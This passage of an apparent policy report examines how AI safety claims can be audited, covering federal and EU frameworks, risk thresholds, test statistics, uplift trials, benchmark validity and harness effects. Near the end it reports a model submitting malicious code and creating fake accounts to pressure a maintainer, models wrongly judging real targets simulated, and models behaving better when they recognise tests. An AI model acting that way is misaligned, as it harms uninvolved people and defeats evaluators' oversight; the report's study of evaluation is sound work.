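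The order also provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's machine-written summary, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The framework is confidential. In September a group of advocacy organisations wrote to the president that it "must be public" (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

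If a developer announces that its new model has completed federal testing, readers don't know whether the government measured the model against a limit, compared it with an earlier model or only recorded observations. Officials may have found the results reassuring, or they may have been alarmed but chosen not to intervene. In GAO's terms, a criterion that readers can't see is not understandable to them, and they can't check whether it omits significant information.

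There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. A published test of whether a model can break into military networks could help attackers, and developers could train their models on published questions. But the standard can be public even if the questions are secret. A driving examiner can publish the skills a driver needs and the number of errors allowed without announcing the route. The government could publish the kinds of ability it tests, the level that would cause concern and what happens when a model reaches it.

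If some thresholds are sensitive too, as they may be, a reviewer with a security clearance who is independent of both the testers and the developer could examine them and report publicly on whether they are suitable. GAO's standards already let auditors omit classified or sensitive material from a public report if they disclose the omission and the reason for it. Readers would have to trust the reviewer instead of the developer or the agency that ran the tests.

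### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act is public and sets more detailed requirements. It puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that is presumed to include any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

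The Act doesn't explain in detail how to do this. Independent experts drafted a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Providers that sign can use it to show that they meet their duties until formal European standards are ready. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

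The safety chapter requires a provider to identify the systemic risks of its model, analyse each one, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable. The analysis must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, but a signatory can't remove harmful manipulation from its analysis under the Code.

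The provider sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, normally by defining tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The provider must explain how it uses the tiers, justify why this keeps risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for test errors and for safeguards that weaken or fail.

For example, a provider might define a tier at which its model lets a biology graduate complete 60% of the steps in making a known pathogen. If the model reaches 40% in tests, the provider could argue that it is below the tier by an adequate margin. An outsider can use the Code to ask whether 60% is measurable, whether the tests were good enough and whether 20 points is enough of a margin, but the Code doesn't specify whether the tier should be 60% or 30%.

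The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test models. A provider may do without them if its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, can compare a provider's framework and model reports with the Code and reject a weak justification. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers give the Code more authority than the White House accord. If the AI Office repeatedly rejected lenient tiers and published its reasons, it could establish what counts as acceptable, much as courts have defined reasonable care. Until then, two signatories could comply while accepting very different levels of risk.

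### Rules that waited for standards

The AI Act has a separate set of rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or assessing people's credit. The rules apply based on how a system is used, regardless of how powerful its model is. They require, among other things, that remaining risks be "acceptable" and accuracy be "appropriate".

Technical standards are supposed to turn the law's wording into something a company can test. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been writing them at the European Commission's request. A company that follows the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law, so it will know in advance what a regulator is likely to accept.

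The standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, and most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the rules until standards and other support were available, with final dates after which the rules would apply regardless. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The high-risk rules are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

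Europe therefore postponed the legal duty so that the standard-writers would have more time, whereas the signatories of the White House accord will have auditors before they have standards. With the later European dates, a company will probably know what "appropriate" accuracy means before anyone can punish it for falling short. But people who apply for jobs or loans will wait at least 16 months longer for the protection.

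The delay also shows how slow this work is even for comparatively familiar products. Engineers have long measured whether credit models predict defaults. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that there is little agreement about the key risks of AI or how they might arise, and that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want to measure. A legislature can more easily require a framework, a named manager and an annual audit than agree on how dangerous a model may be.

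### What a technical standard can certify

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must have an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and address risks, audit itself and keep improving. An outside certification body checks whether it meets the standard. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate from Schellman, Desai's firm.

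A pass shows that the organisation has a working management system within the stated scope. This matters because a company that has never decided who is responsible for a risk is unlikely to control it well. But the organisation sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so a cautious developer and a reckless one could both pass if each documented its criteria and applied them consistently.

Certificates under the standard typically last three years, with yearly visits to check that the system is still running. Gomez and colleagues estimated a rate of about one major release every 110 days. At that rate, a developer could release about ten models on one certificate without any of them having to pass a particular test of dangerous capabilities.

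The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance but does not certify anyone. Its 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. The framework is voluntary and expressly lets organisations decide how much risk to tolerate. The Transparency Coalition calls it the only generally recognised framework of its kind, but that claim overlooks ISO/IEC 42001.

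NIST has also published draft guidance on testing, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (January 2026), which covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. An auditor could use such guidance as a technically developed standard for the quality of a developer's tests, for instance by checking whether the developer defined what it wanted to measure and recorded the settings it used. A model could still be extremely dangerous even if its developer followed all of the guidance and measured it well.

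AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that also works on insurance for agents, created it in 2025. According to Desai, AIUC and the American accountants' institute now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, such as those for security. As part of the offering, assessors also run technical tests on the agent every quarter.

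AIUC-1 comes closest of these standards to examining how a system behaves. Retesting every three months also suits constantly changing software better than a yearly visit. A pass gives a business some evidence that, for example, a customer service agent resisted the attacks the testers tried and had the required controls.

Passing a compliance test doesn't show that the underlying model is safe. An agent that only handles refunds might pass easily, even if the same model could help design a pathogen when used without the refund company's restrictions. A pass also doesn't cover attacks invented since the last test. Desai makes the related point that better methods can't guarantee credible results if the assessors lack expertise or independence.

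No published instrument sets a maximum level of danger that an outside auditor could apply to a frontier model. The unpublished federal framework might contain one, but the public cannot use it.

| Instrument | Criterion | Who wrote it | Paperwork, process or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended | The signatories; each company sets its own minimum standards | Process |
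| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | The developer publishes and follows a framework, reports on its models and makes no misleading claims about catastrophic risk | The legislature; the developer writes the framework | Paperwork and process |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors are competent, independent and registered | The legislature and a state agency; auditors propose their own test methods | Process, for auditors only |
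| Federal pre-release framework | Unpublished | The federal government | Unknown |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The provider analyses set risks and proceeds only if it finds them acceptable | Independent experts; the provider sets the acceptance criteria | Paperwork and process, with an outcome the provider defines |
| EU high-risk rules | Remaining risk is acceptable and accuracy is appropriate for the use | EU legislators; standards bodies are writing the details | All three, but for particular uses of AI |
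| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation has a working AI management system | International standards bodies; the organisation sets its risk criteria | Process |
| NIST guidance | The organisation manages risk and runs tests in recommended ways | NIST | Process, with no certificate |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent has required controls and passes technical tests | AIUC | Process and some outcomes, for agents |

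## Risk thresholds and the amount of evidence they require

Some regulators outside AI set a numerical limit on danger. A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely a given harm may be. It would be the most direct criterion for a claim that an AI system is safe, because an auditor could compare the estimated risk with the limit, just as the licensing office's auditor compared 41 days with 30.

### Limits in aviation and industry

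The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable". A catastrophic failure is one that kills several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, a guidance document for manufacturers, defines "extremely improbable" as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. The limit rises to about one in 10 million for a failure that could kill or seriously injure a few people, and to one in 100,000 for one that causes physical distress and possibly injuries.

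The figure of one in a billion came from accident records. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours. Regulators aimed for less than one. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, so they divided one in 10 million by 100 to get one in a billion for each condition.

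The FAA regards meeting the numerical threshold as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance, and also requires that no single failure be catastrophic. It doesn't expect manufacturers to assign probabilities to mistakes by pilots or mechanics, and its definition of external events excludes sabotage.

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates risks from work, uses two limits for the risk of death. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) puts the upper limit at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for a worker, and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them. The lower limit is 1 in a million per year, and HSE regards risks below it as broadly acceptable. Between the limits, a risk is tolerable only if those responsible keep it as low as reasonably practicable. HSE still says its inspectors use the approach in this document.

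HSE also considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if the accident's estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The Illinois AI law, by contrast, sets no maximum probability.

It would be hard to apply the rule to AI models. HSE based it on the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risks there, and ministers judged them just tolerable after improvements. Politicians had therefore accepted a specific risk to a specific population in return for specific benefits, and nobody has made a comparable decision about an AI model used worldwide. HSE also warns that the rule applies directly only to major industrial installations, and that its limits are guidelines, not "rigid benchmarks".

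### The argument over AI risk thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed that AI developers and regulators start using risk thresholds. A threshold might be that a model must not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of economic damage by more than a certain number of percentage points. Developers' capability thresholds cover only what a model can do, but risk also depends on who can use the model, what they want and how well society defends itself.

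A risk threshold would let a developer compare cyber and biological risks in the same units, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget accordingly. It would also let the developer choose its own safeguards. And because the threshold is set before the results are known, the developer can't see an estimate of 1 in 1,000 and then decide that it is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues accept that the company might then be tempted to produce a lower estimate. An auditor would still be somewhat better off than with the word "acceptable", because an estimate has inputs that the auditor can examine. Setting the limit also means deciding how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost and what to do about uncertainty. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to make these choices.

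The most serious objection is that AI risk estimates are very unreliable. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommended using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. The FAA does something similar with evacuation equipment. It requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead, because too many things can lead to an evacuation for anyone to work out its probability.

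Developers have been slow to state their limits in numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores a framework based on "Critical Capability Levels" at 0% for quantitative risk tolerance, because the framework specified nothing more precise than "severe harm".

### Modelling the risk

Researchers have since tried to improve the estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) divides a risk into scenarios and estimates how often someone starts each one, how likely it is to succeed and how much harm would follow. Suppose criminals attempt 10,000 attacks a year, 1% succeed, and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If an AI model raises the number of attempts to 12,000 and the success rate to 1.5%, 180 attacks succeed and the expected harm rises to $360 million, which is $160 million more than without the model.

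A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine types of cyberattack. Human experts estimated how each part of an attack would change with a model's benchmark scores. They used the Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates over several rounds. The researchers also used language models as simulated experts and combined the estimates by running many random simulations.

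Small errors can grow quickly in such models because the probabilities of the steps in an attack multiply. An attack with five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, works about 3% of the time. At 60% per step, it works almost 8% of the time. An expert who is ten points too optimistic about every step would therefore be wrong about the whole attack by a factor of about 2.5.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of calculation to look for minimum thresholds that could apply to every company. It adds a multiplier for how a developer releases a model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the company's own service, lower for restricted access and possibly higher if anyone can download the model. The paper's figures for cyber risk are illustrative assumptions. It finds the evidence on biological risk too thin to support any numerical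 minimum.

Even the amount of harm that happens without AI is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of $500 billion per year for global cybercrime, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024. A single billion-dollar attack would probably be noticed, but an extra billion dollars spread over thousands of small frauds would not show up in the total. The 2025 methodology suggests reviewing a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, which is a sensible check but would catch only very large errors.

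These models are useful to an auditor mainly because they make a developer's assumptions visible. Two competent modellers would not yet agree on the resulting number, so a pass or fail would depend heavily on which one the developer hired.

### How much a clean test can show

Suppose a regulator avoids these difficulties by limiting something easier to count, such as how often a filter lets through a request for help with a weapon. The auditor needs to know how many tests are enough, which is a question about the sufficiency of the evidence. GAO allows auditors to answer it with statistical methods.

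Say the filter fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*, and passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which a completely clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

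*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

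After 10,000 clean trials, then, the filter could still fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. It might also never fail, since the bound is only the highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor used more than 54,000 coding tasks. Even if it had produced no flags, the bound would have been about 1 in 18,000.

Butler and Finelli made this point about aircraft and similar systems in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies.

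AI developers have one advantage in that they can run huge numbers of short exchanges in parallel, so a few million trials of a filter may be practical. Butler and Finelli acknowledged that testers could establish very low failure rates for a system that gets an input once a month, if they can test each input in a fraction of a second. But testers must also work out whether each answer was right. If an automated grader misses half of the failures, 10,000 clean results provide only as much evidence as 5,000 from a grader that misses none, and the upper bound on the failure rate doubles.

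Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior knowledge should believe. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the observer should give it an even chance of lasting another 1,000. To give it the same chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing. Anyone who is confident that it will last much longer than the test period must therefore get most of that confidence from something other than the test, such as knowledge of how engineers built the program.

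Aviation regulators accept this limitation. The FAA acknowledges that nobody can exhaustively test some complex systems, and lets manufacturers use "development assurance", a planned process for finding and correcting errors in requirements, design and implementation. Littlewood and Strigini had complained that an earlier version of this approach fell far short of the assurance needed. So even aviation, which is known for its risk threshold, doesn't demonstrate by testing that its software meets that threshold.

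### When 3/n is too optimistic

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a tester writes 100 dangerous requests and has a program paraphrase each one 100 times. That makes 10,000 trials, but if the filter treats all the paraphrases of a request alike, only 100 of them are independent. The bound is then 3% rather than 0.03%.

It also assumes that people will use the system under the test conditions. Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases must be statistically representative of real inputs, and that a program's reliability can differ greatly from one user to another. A developer can sample last month's traffic to estimate how often ordinary users will run into a problem, but it will learn little from that sample about people who are trying to cause one.

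An attacker tries requests until one works and then reuses it, rather than drawing them at random, so his success rate may go from zero to nearly 100% in an afternoon. If he publishes the method, other people's success rates rise too. Testers found six universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.3-Codex's filter. An attacker needs only one of them, so the time and skill it takes to find the first is a more meaningful measure than a failure rate calculated by dividing six by the number of failed attempts.

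The system being tested also changes. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that fixing one fault can introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program. Strictly, the count of clean trials goes back to zero after every change. That is too harsh for a corrected typo in a menu, but nobody knows how to calculate how many of the old trials still count after a developer retrains the model.

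Designers can reduce the burden on any one component by adding others. UK nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cite assume that safety-critical software will never do better than one failure in 10,000 demands, so plants need separate safety mechanisms. An AI developer can likewise put two filters in a row, but has to measure how often both miss the same dangerous request. If each filter misses one in 1,000 and their failures are independent, one in a million gets past both. But a request that gets past the first filter is probably a difficult one. If the second misses one in ten of those, the combined rate is one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher.

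### Catastrophes with no track record

Aviation regulators could start from past accidents, but there is no comparable series of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a *base rate*, the frequency of an event in past cases. By the same 3/*n* formula, confirming HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 per year from experience alone would take about 15,000 years without a disaster. Engineers at a chemical plant can avoid that wait by estimating risk from records of how often valves and pumps fail, but nobody has such records for the parts of an AI-assisted attack.

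The fact that none of a developer's earlier models caused a catastrophe is weak evidence that the next one won't. Littlewood and Strigini considered a similar argument about software methods that had always worked before. Starting from ignorance, after *n* successes in *n* attempts, the probability of success next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). For ten successful models this gives 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of failure. The real chance is probably higher, because the formula treats the new model as similar to the old ones, and developers release new models because they can do more.

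### Uplift and its baseline

Nobody can observe how often AI leads to a biological attack, so researchers study a possible contributor, *uplift*, which is the amount by which a model improves what people can do. If 40% of novices complete a laboratory task with a model's help, that figure alone doesn't measure uplift, because 40% might have completed it with a search engine. Researchers need a comparison group without the model, and they should preferably assign people to the groups at random.

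The largest public randomised trial of this sort is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Earlier hands-on studies mostly had ten or fewer participants or covered short tasks. This one had 153 novices, who worked in a physical laboratory on tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from genetic material. One group could use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, while the other could use only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance and had the results independently adjudicated.

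About four people (5.2%) in the LLM group completed the core workflow, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet group. The LLM group did better on most individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, though chance could explain that difference too. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

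Too few people completed the workflow for the trial to show that the models didn't help. A rough 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from nine percentage points worse with an LLM to six points better, and six points would nearly double the internet group's rate, which was under 7%. The trial makes a huge effect on complete novices unlikely but doesn't rule out a moderate one. It tested models from mid-2025, and developers had already released stronger ones when the results appeared in February 2026.

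Other studies also have small samples. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used computer-based tasks, which are much cheaper than laboratory work, but had only ten participants without a scientific background and 47 with a scientific background. Most of the 47 completed a single task.

The baseline also changes over time. An internet search in 2026 may return an AI-written answer, and anyone can download a capable model, so the comparison group is no longer free of AI. Anterola and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's 2025 cyber threshold specified a comparison "without generative AI", whereas OpenAI's thresholds specified none. A fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year, because real attackers have AI.

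Comparing each model only with what is already available has a worse flaw, which is that it can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If ten successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by 20% relative to the one before, every developer can truthfully report modest uplift, yet the chance ends up more than six times what it was at the start. An auditor would do well to ask for both this comparison, which helps show what one release adds, and a comparison with a fixed baseline, which shows the total increase in danger.

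### Showing a threshold is crossed or ruling it out

When the evidence is this uncertain, the same data and threshold can lead to different decisions depending on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards once a model doubles a novice's chance of success on a typical laboratory task. The biology trial's estimate was a factor of 1.4, with a range up to 2.62. The company can carry on as before if someone has to show that the threshold has been crossed, but it must add the safeguards if it has to rule that out, because a doubling is well within the range.

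Anthropic faced this choice in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy required a higher tier of protection for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't determined that the model had crossed this threshold, but it could no longer clearly rule it out, as it had for earlier models. In one small trial, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% on average with the model's help, and 25% with only the internet. Anthropic applied the higher tier as a precaution, with filters for content related to these weapons and tighter security for the model's weights.

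OpenAI has since taken the same approach to cybersecurity, first with GPT-5.3-Codex and then with Astra. The precaution looks well judged for Astra, because about a month later OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for proof, the model would have had weaker safeguards than it needed in the meantime.

Developers don't apply the approach everywhere, as OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex's autonomy showed. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of its higher threshold for novel weapons, "with some uncertainty". "Some uncertainty" could mean a 5% or a 40% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, and most people would want different safeguards for each.

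There are reasonable arguments against always requiring developers to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. This may be impossible for any capable model, particularly one that gets top marks on the available tests, and the threshold would then no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Strong filters also hinder legitimate biologists and security researchers. These drawbacks are easier to justify when the possible harm is thousands of deaths than when it is a rise in petty fraud.

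Putting the burden of proof on the developer gives it better incentives. A company benefits from small, inconclusive tests when others have to show danger. Having to rule danger out gives it a reason to pay for larger tests, which might narrow the range enough to release it from the safeguards. The FAA already expects the manufacturer to provide convincing evidence that a catastrophic failure won't occur in service.

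An auditor could apply either rule if the developer wrote it down in advance, along with how much doubt it would accept. For example, a policy might require stronger safeguards unless the upper end of the 95% range for uplift, measured against a named baseline, is below 2. An auditor who found an upper end of 2.62 and no extra safeguards would have a finding.

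## Whether AI evaluations measure what safety claims assert

Even a precise estimate is of little use to an auditor if the test measured the wrong thing. Under GAO's standards, a large amount of evidence doesn't make up for a lack of relevance, validity or reliability. AI developers publish plenty of evidence, so the auditor's harder job is to determine which results are relevant to which claims.

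### What the tests leave out

A test of whether a model makes up facts is useful, but it is almost irrelevant to a claim about whether the model could copy itself to another computer.

Most public tests are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned the tendency to make up facts and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None of it concerned evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice have to analyse the risk of losing control of a model. On these figures, public benchmarks would not help them do this, so they have to use private tests, which outsiders usually can't examine.

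Benchmarks that do address safety have gaps too. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 81% tested only for risks specified in advance, for example by trying a fixed list of known jailbreaks, and that 68% used single exchanges. A model's reply to one message is weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it works for hours with access to email and a company's code. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and advise treating the exact counts as indicative, but the imbalance is large enough that some miscounting would not change the overall finding.

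### Construct validity

Many safety claims are about qualities that nobody can measure directly, such as harmlessness or reasoning ability. Psychologists call such a quality a *construct*. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores are good evidence about the construct.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) illustrates this with GSM8K, a popular set of school maths word problems. The model gives a short answer and a program checks whether it is right. Its creators described GSM8K as useful for probing a model's informal reasoning. But a model could fail a problem because it misread the question or made an arithmetic mistake, and it could pass because the problem was in its training data. Models did significantly worse on a new set of similar problems, which suggests that some models had benefited from seeing the originals. The paper concludes that GSM8K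 is generally valid for measuring performance on school maths problems, but that readers need more care when they interpret the scores as evidence of logical reasoning.

Safety claims often require a larger inference from test results. For example, a model might answer every exam question about viruses correctly and still be no help to a novice whose cell cultures keep dying. The exam would then be a poor test of uplift, even though it validly measures knowledge.

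Bean and colleagues wanted to know how often the people who design benchmarks deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences, narrowed them down with keywords and a language model, and gave the remaining 522 to 29 expert reviewers, who kept 445. Among these 445 benchmarks:

- 78.2% defined what they were trying to measure, though almost half of those definitions were contested
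- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark was valid
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results
- fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks

The reviewers had to make difficult judgments, and when two of them coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The review also left out tests that companies had developed in-house and never published at a conference, so it doesn't show that those tests are invalid. They include much of the evidence behind claims about weapons and cyberattacks. But under GAO's standards, evidence has a limitation if nobody has assessed its validity, and an auditor couldn't assume that the private tests are better than the published ones.

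Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, went further by running the tests themselves. (This Desai is a researcher at the University of Michigan, not the head of Schellman.) They reasoned that two tests that measure the same quality should rank models in a similar order, while tests that measure different qualities should agree less. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, then dropped eight that barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

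Scores on benchmarks of abilities such as reasoning and knowledge correlated well with each other. A reasoning test often correlated as closely with a knowledge test as with another reasoning test, so the two kinds of test may not measure separate abilities. Safety benchmarks that shared a label often correlated only weakly. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so a good result on one test sometimes did not predict a good result on another.

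BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions like "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests. A developer could therefore raise a model's BBQ score by improving its reasoning, without making it less biased. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new commercial model.

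Weak agreement doesn't prove that the tests are bad. Desai and colleagues point out that safety concepts may have several parts, so a model could treat women fairly but immigrants unfairly. But if bias has several parts, one test can't support a general claim that a model is unbiased. The same applies to averages. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that HELM Safety combines five benchmarks into a single score that people commonly read as a measure of a model's safety. If the tests in an average rank models differently, the top-ranked model can depend on which tests the designers included.

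Even a valid measure of refusals doesn't measure harm. Yu and colleagues combined Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates with estimates of how often users send each type of request. The model refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxic content. Although these rates are similar, the researchers estimated that about 1 in 100,000 real messages would be a self-harm request that the model didn't refuse, compared with about 7 in 100,000 for hate. To estimate harm, they would also need to know what the answers contained and what people did with them.

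### Two scores for the same model

AI tests often have reliability problems because their results can depend heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember and which tools it can use.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much the harness can affect a score. It is a set of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100%. It did so in November 2026 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, according to results from the test's creators that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

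The same gap had appeared with the previous model. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. Depending on how much the model was set to reason before acting, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness but never fell below 96.7% on the adapted one.

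OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that its settings better reflect what customers get because its products use them. ARC Prize replied that a standard approach without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

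GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% seems to reflect both the model and the software around it. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the score to the software, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in July and reached only 38.3%, although on a different set of games, so the newer model must also have contributed a lot.

Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores can be correct, because they measure different things. An auditor comparing models from different companies should use 70.3%, since the standard harness is the same for every model. For a claim about the most that GPT-6.2 Astra can do, the auditor should use 100%, since the model did solve the games under the conditions that produced that score, even though it did worse under others.

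The choice of harness matters more when the test measures a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model scores 80% on a hacking test, and the model scores 70% with a standard harness and 100% with a better one. The developer could truthfully report the 70% and carry on without the safeguards. But a skilled attacker will build the best harness they can, so the 100% is the relevant figure. The auditor should treat even that as a minimum estimate of the model's capability, because someone may later find a better harness.

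The lower figure is still useful for some safety claims. If a developer claims that its model gives little help to people without technical skills, the auditor should want to know how well the model works with the tools those people would have. Safety frameworks could avoid much of this dispute by specifying the harness, reasoning setting and tools for each threshold.

### When models recognise a test

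Testers also need to know whether a model behaves the same way outside the test. People drive more carefully during a driving test, and a model may behave differently if it treats a task as an exercise rather than as real work.

This question became more urgent after an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI (2026) reports that models in its cybersecurity evaluations took unsanctioned actions against real people unconnected to the tests. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

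Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations for AISI. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was particularly prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies showed similar results.

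If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results will make it look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but in only 0.1% of the tests it recognises, and it recognises 80% of tests. The testers will see a rate of about 0.28% (0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1%), less than a third of the true rate. Running more tests will make this estimate more precise but won't bring it closer to 1%.

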